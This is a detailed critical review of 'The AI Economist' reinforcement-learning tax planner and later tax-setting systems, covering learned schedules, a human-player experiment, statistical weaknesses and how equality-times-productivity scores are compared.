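### The rates in each bracket

The researchers published the learned rates as charts, and the table summarises how they described them for the four-agent economy.

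| Bracket (coins) | 2020 | 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9.7 | Mixed | Rose during training |
| 9.7 to 39 | Mixed | Among the lowest |
| 39 to 84 | Mixed | Among the highest |
| 84 to 160 | Mixed | Among the highest |
| 160 to 204 | Lower | Among the lowest |
| 204 to 510 | Lower | Among the lowest |
| Above 510 | Higher | Stayed low during training |

The 2020 version of *The AI Economist* compares the planner's rates with the baselines', while the later versions mainly compare the planner's rates with one another. For the 2020 version, "mixed" means that some of the planner's rates below 160 coins were higher than the baselines' and others were lower. All the descriptions are of average rates, because the planner can choose new rates every tax year.

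In 2020 the planner maximised equality times productivity. For the later chart, the researchers do not state whether the planner maximised that product or inverse-income-weighted welfare. The omission matters less because they report that the two objectives produced similar tax schedules with four agents.

### Why the two versions differ

The two schedules are more alike than their descriptions suggest. Both have low rates between 160 and 510 coins, and the mixed rates in the 2020 schedule could well include the later schedule's low rates on 9.7 to 39 coins and high rates on 39 to 160. In 2020 the researchers also trained planners with a weaker entropy bonus. The schedule they chose from these planners for human players had higher rates than the baselines on 39 to 160 coins.

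The clearest difference is in the top bracket, where the 2020 planner's average rate was above the US rate of 37 per cent. The researchers presented this as one of their main findings, but it may be partly a side effect of the entropy bonus, which rewards the planner for varied choices. If nobody earns more than 510 coins, the top rate has no effect on equality times productivity, and the planner can maximise the bonus by choosing every rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally often, which gives an average of about 50 per cent. Incomes above 510 coins must have been uncommon in 2020, since even the most skilled agent had to build 23 houses in a 100-step year to earn that much, assuming it bought no materials.

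The later results count against this explanation. Incomes above 510 coins were 92 per cent rarer under the planner than under the baselines, and the entropy bonus was slightly stronger than in 2020, yet the researchers describe the top rate as low. Knowing how much the 2020 planner's choices varied would help to test the explanation, but the 2020 chart does not show this.

The two versions also differ in the agents' starting places, the planner's observations and the length of training. Training length is a plausible cause of the difference in tax schedules. The 2021 version of *The AI Economist* compares the same planner after 250 million and one billion steps, and the planner raised its rates on the first, third and fourth brackets between those points. The 2020 planner trained for only 400 million steps, so it may have stopped partway towards the later schedule, although the researchers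 considered its policies stable. They do not report changing one setting at a time, so the cause remains uncertain.

### How high middle rates can tax the richest agent

High tax rates on middle incomes can reduce inequality because much of the tax they raise comes from high earners. Suppose the rate is 60 per cent on income between 39 and 160 coins and 10 per cent on everything else. These rates are invented, but their shape is close to the one described in 2021. An agent that earns 300 coins owes 90.5 coins, almost the same as under a flat tax of 30 per cent.

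However, the invented schedule taxes the most skilled agent's next coin at only 10 per cent, so the agent has more reason to keep building. In an earlier example, this agent held 1,000 coins and needed 2.2 units of labour to build one more house. After tax and its share of the refund, the coins from that house are worth about 2.7 units of utility under the invented schedule but only 2.25 under the flat tax. The agent would build in both cases, but under the flat tax a small rise in the price of wood would stop it.

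The drawback is that agents who earn between 39 and 160 coins have much less reason to earn more. This affects many agents, because the researchers tuned the economy to resemble the American income distribution, in which many people are in that range.

The results fit this account reasonably well. As the planner raised its middle rates during training, incomes before tax changed little while incomes after tax became more equal. At the end of training, the most skilled agent transferred 46 per cent more to the others than under the baselines. That comparison must be with the US rates, the Saez tax or both, because an untaxed economy has no transfers. Equality was at least 9 per cent higher than under the baselines, and incomes between 204 and 510 coins, where the planner's rates were low, were at least 64 per cent more common.

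The higher rate on the first 9.7 coins probably has little effect. If every agent earns more than that, they all pay the same tax on those coins and get it back in equal shares. At a rate of 50 per cent, each would pay 4.85 coins and get 4.85 back. The rate redistributes money only in years when at least one agent earns less than 9.7 coins.

### More trade and more specialisation

In 2020 the researchers compared the agents' work under the planner and under the Saez tax. The less skilled agents earned their income by gathering and selling materials under both, but they gathered less under the Saez tax. The most skilled agent made up for this by gathering more materials itself, and income from building fell. Under the planner, the most skilled agent bought more materials from the others, so the poorer agents gained from the market as well as from redistribution.

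A likely reason is that the Saez tax puts its highest marginal rates on small incomes. Suppose a gatherer has 200 coins and can sell a unit of wood for 4 coins. If the wood is three steps away, fetching and selling it takes 0.89 units of labour. At a marginal rate of 10 per cent, the gatherer keeps a net 3.7 coins, worth 1.09 units of utility, so the trip is worthwhile. At 50 per cent, it keeps a net 2.5 coins, worth only 0.74 units, so it is better off not making the trip.

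This could also explain the low rate on income between 9.7 and 39 coins in the later schedule. In the outside programmer's untaxed run, the three agents other than the main builder averaged about 36 coins a year. If gatherers in the researchers' own runs earned similar amounts, a low rate in that bracket would encourage them to keep selling.

In the later experiments, the less skilled agents earned 9 per cent more from trade under the planner. If the two least skilled agents are also the poorest, each coin they earn from sales adds 2 (for the poorest) or 4/3 (for the second poorest) to equality times productivity. This is at least as much as the 4/3 added by taxing a coin from the richest agent and splitting it equally among the other three.

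### How a tax rate affects agents who never pay it

Because agents trade, a higher tax rate on income between 204 and 510 coins lowers the incomes of the two least skilled agents, as explained in the previous section. The next table is an invented example in which the most skilled agent buys all its wood from one gatherer and all its stone from another.

| | Rate of 10% | Rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
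| Houses built in the year | 20 | 18 |
| Price of a unit of wood or stone | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Builder's income before tax | 284.0 | 262.8 |
| Tax on its income above 204.1 coins | 8.0 | 17.6 |
| Each gatherer's sales | 80.0 | 68.4 |

The higher rate raises 9.6 more coins in tax, which adds 9.6 to the product once the simulation shares them out. But each gatherer loses 11.6 coins of sales because the builder buys less and the price falls. If the gatherers are the two poorest agents, these losses lower the product by 38.7, leaving aside tax on the gatherers' own incomes. The product then falls by about 29 overall, even though the government collects more tax.

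The real effect could be smaller or larger, because the builder's response in the example is an assumption. The evidence in the 2022 version of *The AI Economist* is a chart of how the gatherers' incomes and the average trading price varied with the tax rate. The planner chooses its rates after observing the economy, so years with high rates may also differ in other ways. For example, if it tends to raise the rate late in an episode, the builder is already rich and has less reason to work, whatever the tax rate. The paper's main text does not describe an experiment that varied only this rate. The direction of the effect is still plausible, and it would give the planner a good reason to keep rates low between 160 and 510 coins.

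### Tax gaming

Agents can also reduce their tax by changing when they earn. The researchers call this tax gaming and distinguish it from evasion, because agents cannot hide income. A builder can buy materials in one year, which lowers its taxable income, and build with them in the next.

Suppose an agent earns 240 coins over two years, either 120 in each year or 20 in one and 220 in the other. The table shows its total tax under three schedules, before it receives its equal share of the revenue. The falling rates are invented and drop by 10 percentage points per bracket, from 70 per cent in the first to 10 per cent in the last. The third schedule is the earlier invented one, which taxes income between 39 and 160 coins at 60 per cent and all other income at 10 per cent.

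| Schedule | Tax on 120 and 120 | Tax on 20 and 220 | Effect of alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rates | 45.9 | 54.4 | 8.5 more |
| Falling rates | 122.7 | 106.8 | 15.9 less |
| High middle rates | 104.5 | 84.6 | 19.9 less |

Moving a coin of income from the low-income year to the high-income year saves tax at the low year's marginal rate but adds tax at the high year's. The agent therefore pays less tax overall if marginal rates fall with income and more if they rise. When middle rates are high, alternating between low and high incomes reduces the amount taxed at 60 per cent over the two years from 161 coins to 121.

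The same schedule discourages gatherers from alternating between low and high incomes. An agent that earns 30 coins in each of two years owes 6 coins in total, but one that earns nothing in one year and 60 in the other owes 16.3. A schedule with high middle rates can therefore tax the rich less when their incomes are uneven and the poor less when their incomes are steady.

In 2020 the researchers attributed tax gaming under both the Saez tax and the planner to low top rates. This conflicts with their finding that the planner's top rate was higher than the baselines'. The planner's low rates between 160 and 510 coins are enough to explain why workers gained from gaming its tax.

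To measure gaming, the researchers compared the tax an agent owed with what it would have owed on the same total income spread evenly over the ten years. In their 2020 example, the most skilled agent's income varied considerably from year to year, which lowered its tax. They did not find gaming under the US rates.

The tax comparison alone is weak evidence that agents learned to alternate on purpose. Uneven income lowers an agent's total tax if marginal rates fall as income rises, and raises it if they increase, whatever the cause. Materials reappear at random, for example, so a builder can have good and bad years by luck. The evidence would be stronger if the most skilled agent's income varied more under the Saez tax than in an untaxed economy, where alternating brings no gain.

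Uneven income, whatever its cause, reduces the revenue available for redistribution. The 2022 article reports that the planner lost more revenue as gaming increased but still collected more overall than the baselines.

### How the schedules changed with the economy

In the later experiments, the researchers trained planners in 12 settings, one for each combination of six scenarios and two objectives. They measured the distance between two schedules as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their rates. The median distance was 0.15 between runs in the same setting and 0.57 between runs in different settings. These distances are equivalent to gaps of about 6 and 22 percentage points in every one of the seven brackets.

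Two runs from the same setting produced more similar tax schedules than two runs from different settings about 98 per cent of the time. The researchers also report a p-value below 10^−200, but this is less meaningful because their test treats some 3,000 pairs as independent when they come from only 80 training runs. Even so, the schedules clearly depend on the setting and not just on the particular run. This does not show that they are optimal, since repeated runs of one learning method can all stop at the same inferior schedule.

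With ten agents on the four-quadrant map, the two objectives led to different schedules, especially for incomes between 9 and 160 coins. In Split-World, the rates depended on which agents started in the upper half, the only half with wood. When the planner maximised equality times productivity, it set lower rates on incomes of 204 to 510 coins than on those of 0 to 84 if the two most skilled agents started in the upper half, and higher rates if they started in the lower half.

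This reversal is hard to explain. Skilled builders in the lower half have to buy all their wood from less skilled agents, so a high tax on the builders should particularly harm the sellers. That would be a reason for lower rates on high incomes, but the planner set higher ones. Perhaps the agents with high incomes in that scenario were wood sellers who could charge high prices, and taxing them barely reduced the supply. The main text does not include the results that would test this idea, such as which agents earned more than 204 coins.

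### Adaptability or overfitting

The researchers acknowledge that "it is not possible to provide an intuitive explanation" of these schedules, because the environments are so complex. They take the differences in schedules between scenarios as evidence that the method is adaptable, since each schedule maximises welfare in its own economy. But the planner would also learn different schedules if it were fitting accidental features of each simulation.

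With only four agents, this is a serious possibility. Every agent faces the same schedule, but if only one ever earns more than 204 coins, the rate above that level is in effect a personal tax on that agent. The researchers also used the same set of building skills in every episode, so the planner can fit its seven rates closely to those four workers and never has to find rates that would suit a different group.

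Other features of the simulation could influence the schedule. A tax year of 100 steps limits how much income a builder can move from one year to the next, and the price limit of 10 coins restricts how much gatherers can charge when materials are scarce. It would be useful for the schedule to adapt when the income distribution changes. But if a different price limit changed the schedule just as much, the rates would be better evidence about the game than about taxation.

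The distances between schedules cannot separate these cases, because they measure how much the rates differ, not how much the differences matter. Researchers could take the schedule learned in one scenario, train new agents under it in another and compare the result with that scenario's own schedule. A small loss would mean that many of the differences are unimportant, while a large one would confirm that each economy needs its own rates but also mean that a schedule learned in the wrong simulation could do real damage. Researchers could also change the agents' skills slightly after training the planner, to see how much of its lead remains.

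### Simpler schedules

It is hard to understand why the neural network set the planner's seven rates as it did and when it will change them, though anyone can calculate a tax bill from the rates. The 2022 article suggests a trade-off between simplicity and welfare, because the planner's schedules scored higher than the simpler US and Saez schedules. It leaves measuring that trade-off to future work.

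The comparison with those baselines is a poor measure of how much performance is lost by using a simple tax schedule, because neither baseline had seven rates fitted to the planner's objective. The linear planner of 2020 also did badly, but only its rule for choosing rates was simple, and the rates could still go up and down from bracket to bracket.

The language model that sets taxes in *LLM Economist* proposes piecewise-linear schedules, which are about as easy to read as the seven rates in Gather-Trade-Build. A language model can also explain its proposals, but researchers would still need to test whether the explanations are correct, for example by changing one rate and checking whether the agents respond as the model predicted.

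Training a planner that cannot set a lower rate on a higher bracket would measure more directly how much a simpler schedule reduces the product of equality and productivity. The researchers already blocked high rates early in training, and they could block rates that fall as income rises in the same way. The agents would then gain nothing by alternating between high and low incomes under a fixed schedule, and the rates would have the familiar shape of a progressive tax. If the product fell by only 1 or 2 per cent, the benefit of irregular rates would hardly justify the difficulty of explaining them.

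## Testing a learned schedule with human players

In 2020 the researchers tested a learned tax schedule on people. They recruited players in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and put them in groups of four. Each player took the place of one agent on the four-quadrant map. A full session had four episodes, one each under no tax, the US rates, the Saez tax and a schedule from a trained planner. The order was random so practice would not favour any one system.

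Each episode lasted five minutes and a session took about half an hour. Players received $5 plus a bonus of 6 cents per unit of utility, up to a maximum bonus of $10. The average payment was $11.26, including a bonus of about $1.57 per episode. All players came from a pool of about 300 people who had already practised the game without any information about taxes.

### Changes from the simulation

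The researchers removed trading because none of the interfaces they tried was usable enough. Players therefore had to gather their own wood and stone and build their own houses. Moving and gathering no longer counted as labour. To compensate, the researchers raised the labour counted for building a house by half.

| | Simulated agents, 2020 | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | Yes | No |
| Activities that count as labour | Moving, gathering, trading, building | Building |
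| Length of a tax year | 100 steps | 300 steps (30 seconds) |
| Bracket cut-offs | 9.7 to 510.3 coins | 3.2 to 170.1 coins |
| Learned tax | Planner can change rates every year | One fixed schedule |
| Saez tax | Recalculated every year | Average rates from the simulation |

The 2020 version of *The AI Economist* gives the labour required to build a house as 15 units for people and 10 for simulated agents, but its table of settings lists 2.1 for the agents. Under the published utility formula and payments for building houses, even the most skilled player would lose utility by building a first house if it took 15 units. The 15 and 10 are therefore probably on a different scale from the 2.1, and the figure for people on that scale would be 3.15.

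People earned less than the trained agents, so the researchers divided all the bracket cut-offs by three to keep a similar share of incomes in each bracket. This made the brackets narrow compared with the income from building one house. The two middle brackets together covered 39 to 160 coins in the simulation, but about 13 to 54 coins for people. If the most skilled player still earned 22.2 coins per house, two houses were enough to cross that range, compared with five or six in the simulation. Players therefore had less room to adjust their income to the tax rates.

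The screen also showed how many more houses a player could profitably build in the current tax year. The researchers found that this helped players understand the game and made the results less variable. But it weakens the experiment as a test of how people respond to taxes, because a program had already calculated when they should stop building. In the exit survey, the researchers asked players whether they had built more houses than "recommended".

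Removing trade probably left less inequality for taxes to correct. If all four players built the same number of houses, the differences in their pay per house would give an equality index of 0.81 without taxes. Perfect equality with no loss of output would then raise the product of equality and productivity by only 23 per cent. In the 2020 simulation, the planner raised equality by 47 per cent, so the index without taxes was at most 0.68. Skilled players had reason to build more houses, however, so inequality among the human players was probably greater than in this calculation.

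### How the researchers chose the Camelback schedule

The researchers called the learned schedule "Camelback" because of its shape. It had higher rates than the other tax systems on incomes between 39 and 160 coins (before the division by three). It came from a planner trained with a weaker entropy bonus.

The researchers chose the schedule from those of several trained planners that had done as well as or better than the standard taxes in the simulation. They report that planners with a stronger entropy bonus "did not generalize as well" to human players, which suggests that they tried more than one schedule with people, although they give no results for the others. Choosing a policy this way is reasonable if the main experiment comes afterwards with fresh data, but the standard taxes did not go through the same selection. The researchers accurately describe the test as "zero-shot", meaning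 they did not retrain the planner on human play, but human play may still have influenced which planner they chose.

The researchers do not explain why they used a fixed schedule instead of letting the planner change the rates each year. There were at least two practical obstacles. Players would have faced seven new rates every 30 seconds, and the planner's network had learned to use market prices and trading volumes, which did not exist in a game without trade. The researchers left taxes that change from year to year for future experiments with people.

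The Saez tax was also at a disadvantage, because its rates came from the simulated agents' incomes instead of the players' own. The experiment therefore compared two schedules designed for simulated workers, and did not test how well Saez's formula works when a government applies it to its own population. The researchers could have recalculated the rates, at least roughly, from the practice episodes.

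### Results from the two batches

The researchers ran the experiment in two batches and reported a different measure for each.

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Formed again for each episode from available players | Same four players throughout |
| Episodes played | 57 | 68 |
| Episodes excluded | 6 | 8 |
| Episodes analysed | 51 | 60 |
| Players in the analysis | 58 | 51 |
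| Measure reported | Equality times productivity | Inverse-income-weighted welfare |
| Camelback significantly better than | No tax | No tax, US rates, Saez tax |

Camelback was comparable to the Saez tax on equality times productivity, the planner's objective. The researchers also describe it as better than the US rates on this measure, but only its lead over no tax was statistically significant. It was significantly better than all three alternatives on welfare weighted by inverse income.

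*Tax Relief the AI Way* reports that the learned policy outperformed the baselines with human players, without distinguishing weighted welfare from equality times productivity. The claim is true of weighted welfare, but readers would naturally misapply it to equality times productivity, because the article had just defined general welfare that way.

### Why the lead over the Saez tax did not reappear

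The result with human players does not confirm the planner's 16 per cent lead over the Saez tax in the 2020 simulation, but it is only weak evidence against that lead.

The planner that achieved that lead could change its rates every year. The researchers describe the fixed Camelback schedule as only "competitive" with the Saez tax in the simulation. Even if it had worked as well with people as with simulated agents, the expected result would have been close to a tie.

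The game also left out trade, which the researchers had named as a source of the planner's advantage. Players could not buy materials from one another, so a tax on the most skilled player could not reduce anyone else's sales. This made Saez's formula better suited to the game than to the simulation. If the researchers' explanation is right, the planner's lead should be smaller without trade, but the experiment cannot confirm this because no group played with trade.

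The sample was also small, with 51 usable episodes in the first batch, or about 13 for each tax system. If scores under the same tax typically differed from their average by 30 per cent, the difference between two averages of 13 episodes would have a standard error of about 12 per cent. A test would then miss a true lead of 16 per cent about three times in four. "Comparable" here means that the researchers found no significant difference, and the true difference could have been substantial in either direction.

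### Problems with the tests and exclusions

For the first batch, the researchers averaged each player's scores under each tax and tested the differences between taxes with a two-sided t-test at the 5 per cent level. But equality times productivity is a score for the whole group, so all four players in an episode have the same value, and counting them separately makes the sample look larger than it is. If groups had stayed together, this would have roughly doubled the test statistic. The effect was probably smaller because the groups changed between episodes, but the statistically significant lead over no tax is still less certain than it appears.

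The test for the second batch avoids this problem by using one score per group. It has a smaller weakness, which is that the groups were not fully independent. The 68 episodes, played four to a session, required at least 17 groups of four players, or 68 places. Only 57 people took part, so some must have played in more than one group.

The second batch would therefore have been better for comparing the taxes on equality times productivity, but the researchers published only its results for weighted welfare and did not explain why. Reporting both measures for both batches would have shown whether Camelback's stronger result came from the measure or from the particular players.

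The researchers also excluded every episode in which the group produced fewer than 1,000 coins, 14 out of 125 in all. They had evidence that some players had lost their connection or never moved, and such episodes say little about taxes. But productivity is one of the two factors in the product, and a tax can itself lower it. An invented example shows how the exclusion could change the ranking of two taxes with the same equality, each tested in ten episodes:

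| | Tax A | Tax B |
|---|---|---|
| Total coins in each episode | 1,500 in all ten | 1,600 in seven, 900 in three |
| Average of all episodes | 1,500 | 1,390 |
| Average after exclusions | 1,500 | 1,600 |

If players gave up in three episodes because of tax B, excluding those episodes removes the evidence of its main fault. This bias would probably favour taxes over no tax, since players have the most reason to build when they keep all their income, and it therefore affects the only significant result for equality times productivity. The researchers could instead have excluded episodes based on connection records and inactivity, or reported the results with and without the exclusions. They do not say whether they chose the 1,000-coin limit before looking at the scores.

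### Blocking and the result on weighted welfare

Players often blocked others from reaching wood and stone, and some found ways to trap people in corners. The trained agents did not do this. The researchers attribute the difference partly to the lack of trade in the human game, since simulated agents could profit from buying materials that others had gathered. They also suggest that people intuitively expect blocking to work. Blocking may also have been more common because standing in someone's way took time but no labour.

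Blocking made productivity vary much more between episodes, according to the researchers' 2020 blog post, also called *The AI Economist*. This variation made differences between taxes harder to detect. Blocking also subjected the schedule to conditions that were absent from its planner's training. The schedule still did about as well as the Saez tax, which is mildly encouraging, although the Saez rates came from the same simulation and faced the same change.

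The result on weighted welfare seems more impressive at first, because the Saez tax should, if anything, have had the advantage on this measure. Its weights are closer to those in weighted welfare, whereas Camelback's planner was trained on equality times productivity.

But weighted welfare can depend almost entirely on one player. If four players end with 20, 300, 400 and 600 coins, the poorest has 87 per cent of the total weight. A player trapped in a corner could easily be that far behind, with little income except an equal share of the tax revenue. Camelback may have scored well mainly because it gave trapped players more money. That would help them, but it would be evidence about how taxes compensate people for being blocked, not about the balance between redistribution and work. The researchers could test this by comparing the taxes only in episodes where nobody was trapped, though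 that would again mean selecting episodes by what happened in them.

The experiment suggests that a schedule learned from simulated agents can work reasonably well with people in a simpler version of the same game. The researchers called the results "encouraging" and a "preliminary suggestion" that the method could apply more widely, but they did not endorse Camelback for real use. The experiment gives no good evidence that a learned schedule is better than Saez's formula at maximising equality times productivity among people.

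### What happened to the experiment later

The researchers left the human experiment out of their later work. The 2021 version of *The AI Economist* states that all the results came from simulation, and the main text of the 2022 version has no human players. It defends the use of rational simulated agents on the grounds that taxation involves high stakes and repeated decisions, and suggests that future researchers could use data on human behaviour to make the agents more realistic. When Salesforce announced the article, it based its claims for the method on simulation results.

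The researchers don't say why they left out the human experiment. They had changed the planner, the training and the agents' starting places since 2020, so the old experiment would not have tested the new results. The later four-agent planner's highest rates fell in the same income range as Camelback's hump, which gives the shape further support from simulations. However, the team did not test the new schedule with people.

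*LLM Economist* gives its simulated workers personas based on census statistics for income and demographics, and has them vote periodically on who sets the taxes. Its tax-setter reached social welfare similar to that of a Saez tax, but because its workers are simulated, this result does not replicate the 2020 experiment with people.

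## The product as a score for later tax-setting systems

Since the original experiments, other researchers have built tax-setting programs and judged them by equality times productivity. Some receive the product as a reward, as the first planner did. For others, the researchers only calculate it afterwards as a score, and the program may have a different goal.

### A rebuilt planner and a rival method

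Yang and colleagues, whose planner accounts for how agents will learn, tested it in Gather-Trade-Build as well as in Escape Room. They used a map of 15 by 15 cells and episodes of only 100 steps, divided into ten tax years of 10 steps each. Their planner's reward at each step is the current value of the product, whereas the original planner's reward is the change in the product. Because these values are added up over the episode, a coin earned at step 10 counts 91 times and one earned at step 90 counts 11 times.

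They compared this planner with the US rates and with their own reconstruction of the original planner, based on the 2020 version of *The AI Economist*, but not with a Saez tax. They trained each system four times and tuned the settings of all the methods equally.

Without staged training, the new planner scored higher than both the US rates and the reconstructed planner. It produced less equality than the US rates but enough extra productivity to make up for it. With staged training, it again beat the reconstructed planner, and it beat the US rates in three runs out of four. In the fourth, its score dropped abruptly after about 150,000 episodes. The reconstructed planner never overtook the US rates, although the original planner had clearly done so.

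This failure is good evidence that the original method is fragile, but weaker evidence that its lead was an accident, because the reconstruction had much less training. It ran for 200,000 episodes with taxes, or 20 million steps, compared with 400 million in 2020. The cap on tax rates rose to 100 per cent within 800,000 steps instead of 54 million. The gaps are smaller when counted in tax years, at 2 million against 4 million for training with taxes and 80,000 against 540,000 for raising the cap. Yang and colleagues suspect that introducing the planner partway through training did more harm than good.

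The two planners' tax schedules agree only in part. Without staged training, the new planner set much higher rates than the US on the first 10 coins and relatively low rates between 10 and 39, as the original team's later planner did. But in one staged-training run that the researchers examined closely, its rates on 39 to 84 coins were well below the US rates, while the original team's planner set some of its highest rates there.

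That run also shows how the score can mislead during training. After 1,300 episodes, the planner taxed skilled agents so heavily that incomes after redistribution were nearly uniform. The agents had not yet adapted, so output did not fall at first and the score reached an early peak. Productivity then collapsed, hit its lowest point at about 8,900 episodes, and recovered only after the planner changed its rates. Yang and colleagues describe the early score as "artificially inflated". In the earlier flat-tax example, a 75 per cent tax would score 170 before anyone responded to it and 98 afterwards. Researchers can avoid this error by freezing the tax policy and training the agents further before measuring the product.

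### Planning with a learned model of the agents

A planner could need less experience if it could predict how agents respond to taxes. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a network that infers each agent's hidden traits, such as building skill, from records of past episodes and uses them to predict what the economy will do next. The planner then practises on predicted episodes as well as real ones. A second network estimates the traits during each episode, so the planner can use them to set tax rates.

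Their tax experiment is close to the original set-up, with four agents, a 25-by-25 map, 1,000 steps and new rates every 100 steps. They compared their planner with two others. One learned by PPO alone, like the original planner, and the other used model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which also trains on predicted episodes but doesn't infer traits. The new planner matched the PPO planner's productivity and produced more equality, so its product was higher. The MBPO planner increased equality but markedly reduced productivity. The researchers published the scores as a chart, without the underlying numbers.

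The product is clearly the score here, but it may not be the reward the planner was trained on. The general method rewards the planner with the sum of the agents' rewards. For the tax experiment, Zhang and colleagues describe the aim as balancing productivity and equality, but give no formula. If the planner maximised the sum of the agents' rewards there too, its higher product would be a side effect.

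The comparison also used only three runs per method, and its error bars show one standard error. With three runs, a 95 per cent confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the average, so the bars make the results look much more certain than they are. According to the table of settings, the MBPO planner's network had no memory, while the other two planners' networks did. That may be why it did badly, since remembering an agent's past income helps to reveal the agent's skill.

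The method's derivation assumes that an agent with given traits always responds to a tax in the same way, but the agents in this experiment kept learning. A planner also achieves more equality with no loss of output before agents have adapted to it, as in the early peak that Yang and colleagues observed. Training the agents further under each finished planner would show whether the advantage lasts.

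Neither study tests the original claim that a learned tax beats Saez's formula. Zhang and colleagues compare learning methods with one another and include no standard tax rules.

### A language model with a verbal goal

*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the trained planner with a language model instructed in words. A language model also runs the 50 households, which decide each month how much to work and how much of their money to spend over a 120-month simulation. From time to time, the tax-setting model receives a list of everyone's income and wealth, the past tax rates, and recent figures for equality and productivity. Its instruction is to choose rates that "build a society that you consider best for society". The prompt does not include the product of equality and productivity, which the researchers use only to score the results.

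TaxAgent had no clear advantage over the Saez tax or the US rates in the first 40 months. It pulled ahead over the next 40 and had the highest product for the rest of the simulation, with equality between 0.6 and 0.75, compared with 0.6 to 0.65 under the US rates. An economy without taxes did worst throughout. Two other language models gave similar results, although with GPT-4o the product dipped slightly after month 100. The researchers do not say how many times they ran each simulation, so some of the lead could be due to chance.

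The untaxed economy had low productivity as well as low equality. Compared with that baseline, redistribution therefore involved no trade-off, and any score that rises with both measures would have ranked the untaxed economy last. Using the product as the score matters only for the comparisons with the other two taxes.

The comparison with the Saez tax may also be faulty. In the notation used earlier, the general formula printed in the paper is:

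τ(z) = (1 − F(z) + e × z × f(z)) / (1 + e × f(z))

Here F is the share of people who earn less than z, f is the density of incomes around z, and e is the elasticity. A higher elasticity lowers the tax rate in Saez's formula but raises it in this version. Suppose half of the people earn less than z and z × f(z) is 0.4. With incomes in thousands of dollars, the denominator is very close to 1, so raising e from 0.25 to 1 raises the rate from 60 to 90 per cent. The formula also gives rates of nearly 100 per cent on the lowest incomes. Wang and colleagues blame the Saez tax's weak long-term score on its high rates for poorer households. If their program used the formula as printed, the weak score comes from a faulty baseline, not from Saez's theory. The paper also prints Saez's correct formula for top earners, so the error could be only in the text.

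The product is harder to interpret when a model's goal is stated in words, because the score then depends on both how well the model sets taxes and how closely its goal matches the researchers'. Wang and colleagues argue that a language model avoids contentious calculations of social welfare, but they still use one to choose the best tax policy. A model whose only goal was equality could have the highest product if the other policies redistributed too little. Even a model that achieved its goal exactly could have a low product if its goal gave equality and productivity different weights than the product does.

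The model may also be reproducing familiar tax policy instead of searching for the best rates. The paper's sample prompt includes one change of schedule, from the US rates to 10, 15, 25, 30, 35, 40 and 45 per cent. These are round numbers that rise in the usual progressive way, quite unlike the irregular schedules that planners learned in Gather-Trade-Build. One example proves little, but the researchers could test this by giving the same model the open-ended goal, then asking it for the highest product, and then for the highest productivity. If the rates barely changed, the model would not be meaningfully optimising any of these goals.

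### Systems with other objectives

*LLM Economist* replaces the product with a different score. Its planner is also a language model, but the prompt includes a numerical score to maximise, which is the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by the worker's pre-tax income. This resembles the inverse-income-weighted welfare in the founding papers, except that the weights do not add up to 1.

Because of this difference, the two scores can move in opposite directions when everyone's income rises. Suppose four untaxed workers have 100 coins each, and their utility follows the formula from Gather-Trade-Build, ignoring labour. Dividing each worker's utility by their income and adding the results gives 1.75. If everyone's income doubles, this sum falls to 1.51, because utility rises less than in proportion to income, while equality times productivity doubles from 400 to 800.

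In the version with seven tax brackets and 100 workers, the language model's schedule scored 93 per cent above the US rates, while a Saez schedule refined by local search scored 114 per cent above. The Saez schedule also scored highest in a version with three brackets and rational workers. The abstract nevertheless describes the planner as improving on Saez solutions. The Saez schedules are not fully independent of the language model's, because the search for them started from its solution.

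In the same experiments, the planner's performance depended heavily on the wording of its prompt. It reached 84.9 per cent of the best known welfare when the prompt told it to explore new rates and to settle on good ones. Without the sentence about exploring, it reached 77.9 per cent, and without the one about settling, 63.0 per cent. TaxAgent's open-ended prompt could be just as sensitive to small changes in wording. The planner also did better with longer tax years, reaching 62.3 per cent when workers had 8 steps to adapt to each schedule and 90 per cent when they had 128, with no further gain from 256.

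Other researchers have used national income instead. Rawat describes TaxAI, a simulated economy with up to 10,000 households, in which Mi and colleagues (2024) compared seven multi-agent learning methods with older optimisation methods on several measures of welfare. In the same economy, the 2025 method that trains households and government in turn raised GDP per person to four times its level under a Saez tax and 19 times its level under the US rates. These ratios cannot be compared with the original planner's lead of 16 or 12 per cent on the product. A Saez tax gives up some income in order to redistribute, and a comparison on GDP includes only the lost income. Even with four times the total income, the product would fall if equality dropped to less than a quarter of its previous level.

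*Economic World Model* (2026) also uses a GDP objective. In its experiments, a language model sets income tax with or without forecasts from a learned model of the economy. The forecasts raised the total reward by about 6 per cent in normal conditions, and by 6.5 per cent in a scenario with an epidemic in 2020. With forecasts, the language model generally set lower and less progressive taxes, and people worked longer hours. This is a sensible way to raise GDP, but if total income rose by 6 per cent, a fall of more than 5.7 per cent in the equality index would lower the product.

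### Why raw scores are not comparable

Even systems that use the product calculate it differently. Suppose four agents earn coins steadily, so that equality times productivity grows by 1 at each step. The table shows the score under three definitions.

| Definition | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Final product | 100 | 200 |
| Final product per agent | 25 | 50 |
| Product added up over all steps | 5,050 | 20,100 |

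The last definition, which Yang and colleagues use, can also rank tax policies differently. If another policy raises the product steadily to 80 in the first 20 steps and keeps it there, its final score after 100 steps is 20 per cent lower than the first policy's. But the sum of its scores over all steps is 7,240, which is 43 per cent higher.

Dividing the product by the number of agents does not make small economies comparable with large ones. The four agents with 10, 20, 30 and 140 coins have a product of 66.7, or 16.7 per agent. With eight agents, two holding each of these amounts, the Gini index is still 0.5, but the correction for group size is smaller, so equality rises from 0.33 to 0.43. The product per agent rises by 29 per cent to 21.4, although the distribution is the same.

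TaxAgent changes both factors. The text describes equality as one minus a normalised Gini index, but the appendix formula for N households is (1 − Gini) × (N − 1) / N, which would give 50 households with equal wealth a score of 0.98 instead of 1. The difference is small for 50 households, and the wealth figures in the sample prompt give about 0.66 under either definition. In a group of four, perfect equality would score only 0.75.

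The change to productivity is more important. In Gather-Trade-Build, agents never spend coins on consumption, so their holdings add up to everything they have earned. TaxAgent's households spend some of their income, but Wang and colleagues define productivity in the main text as average wealth. A household that earns 3,000 dollars and spends 2,900 adds only 100 dollars to total wealth. The score therefore rewards saving, and an economy that produces more could score lower because its people consume more.

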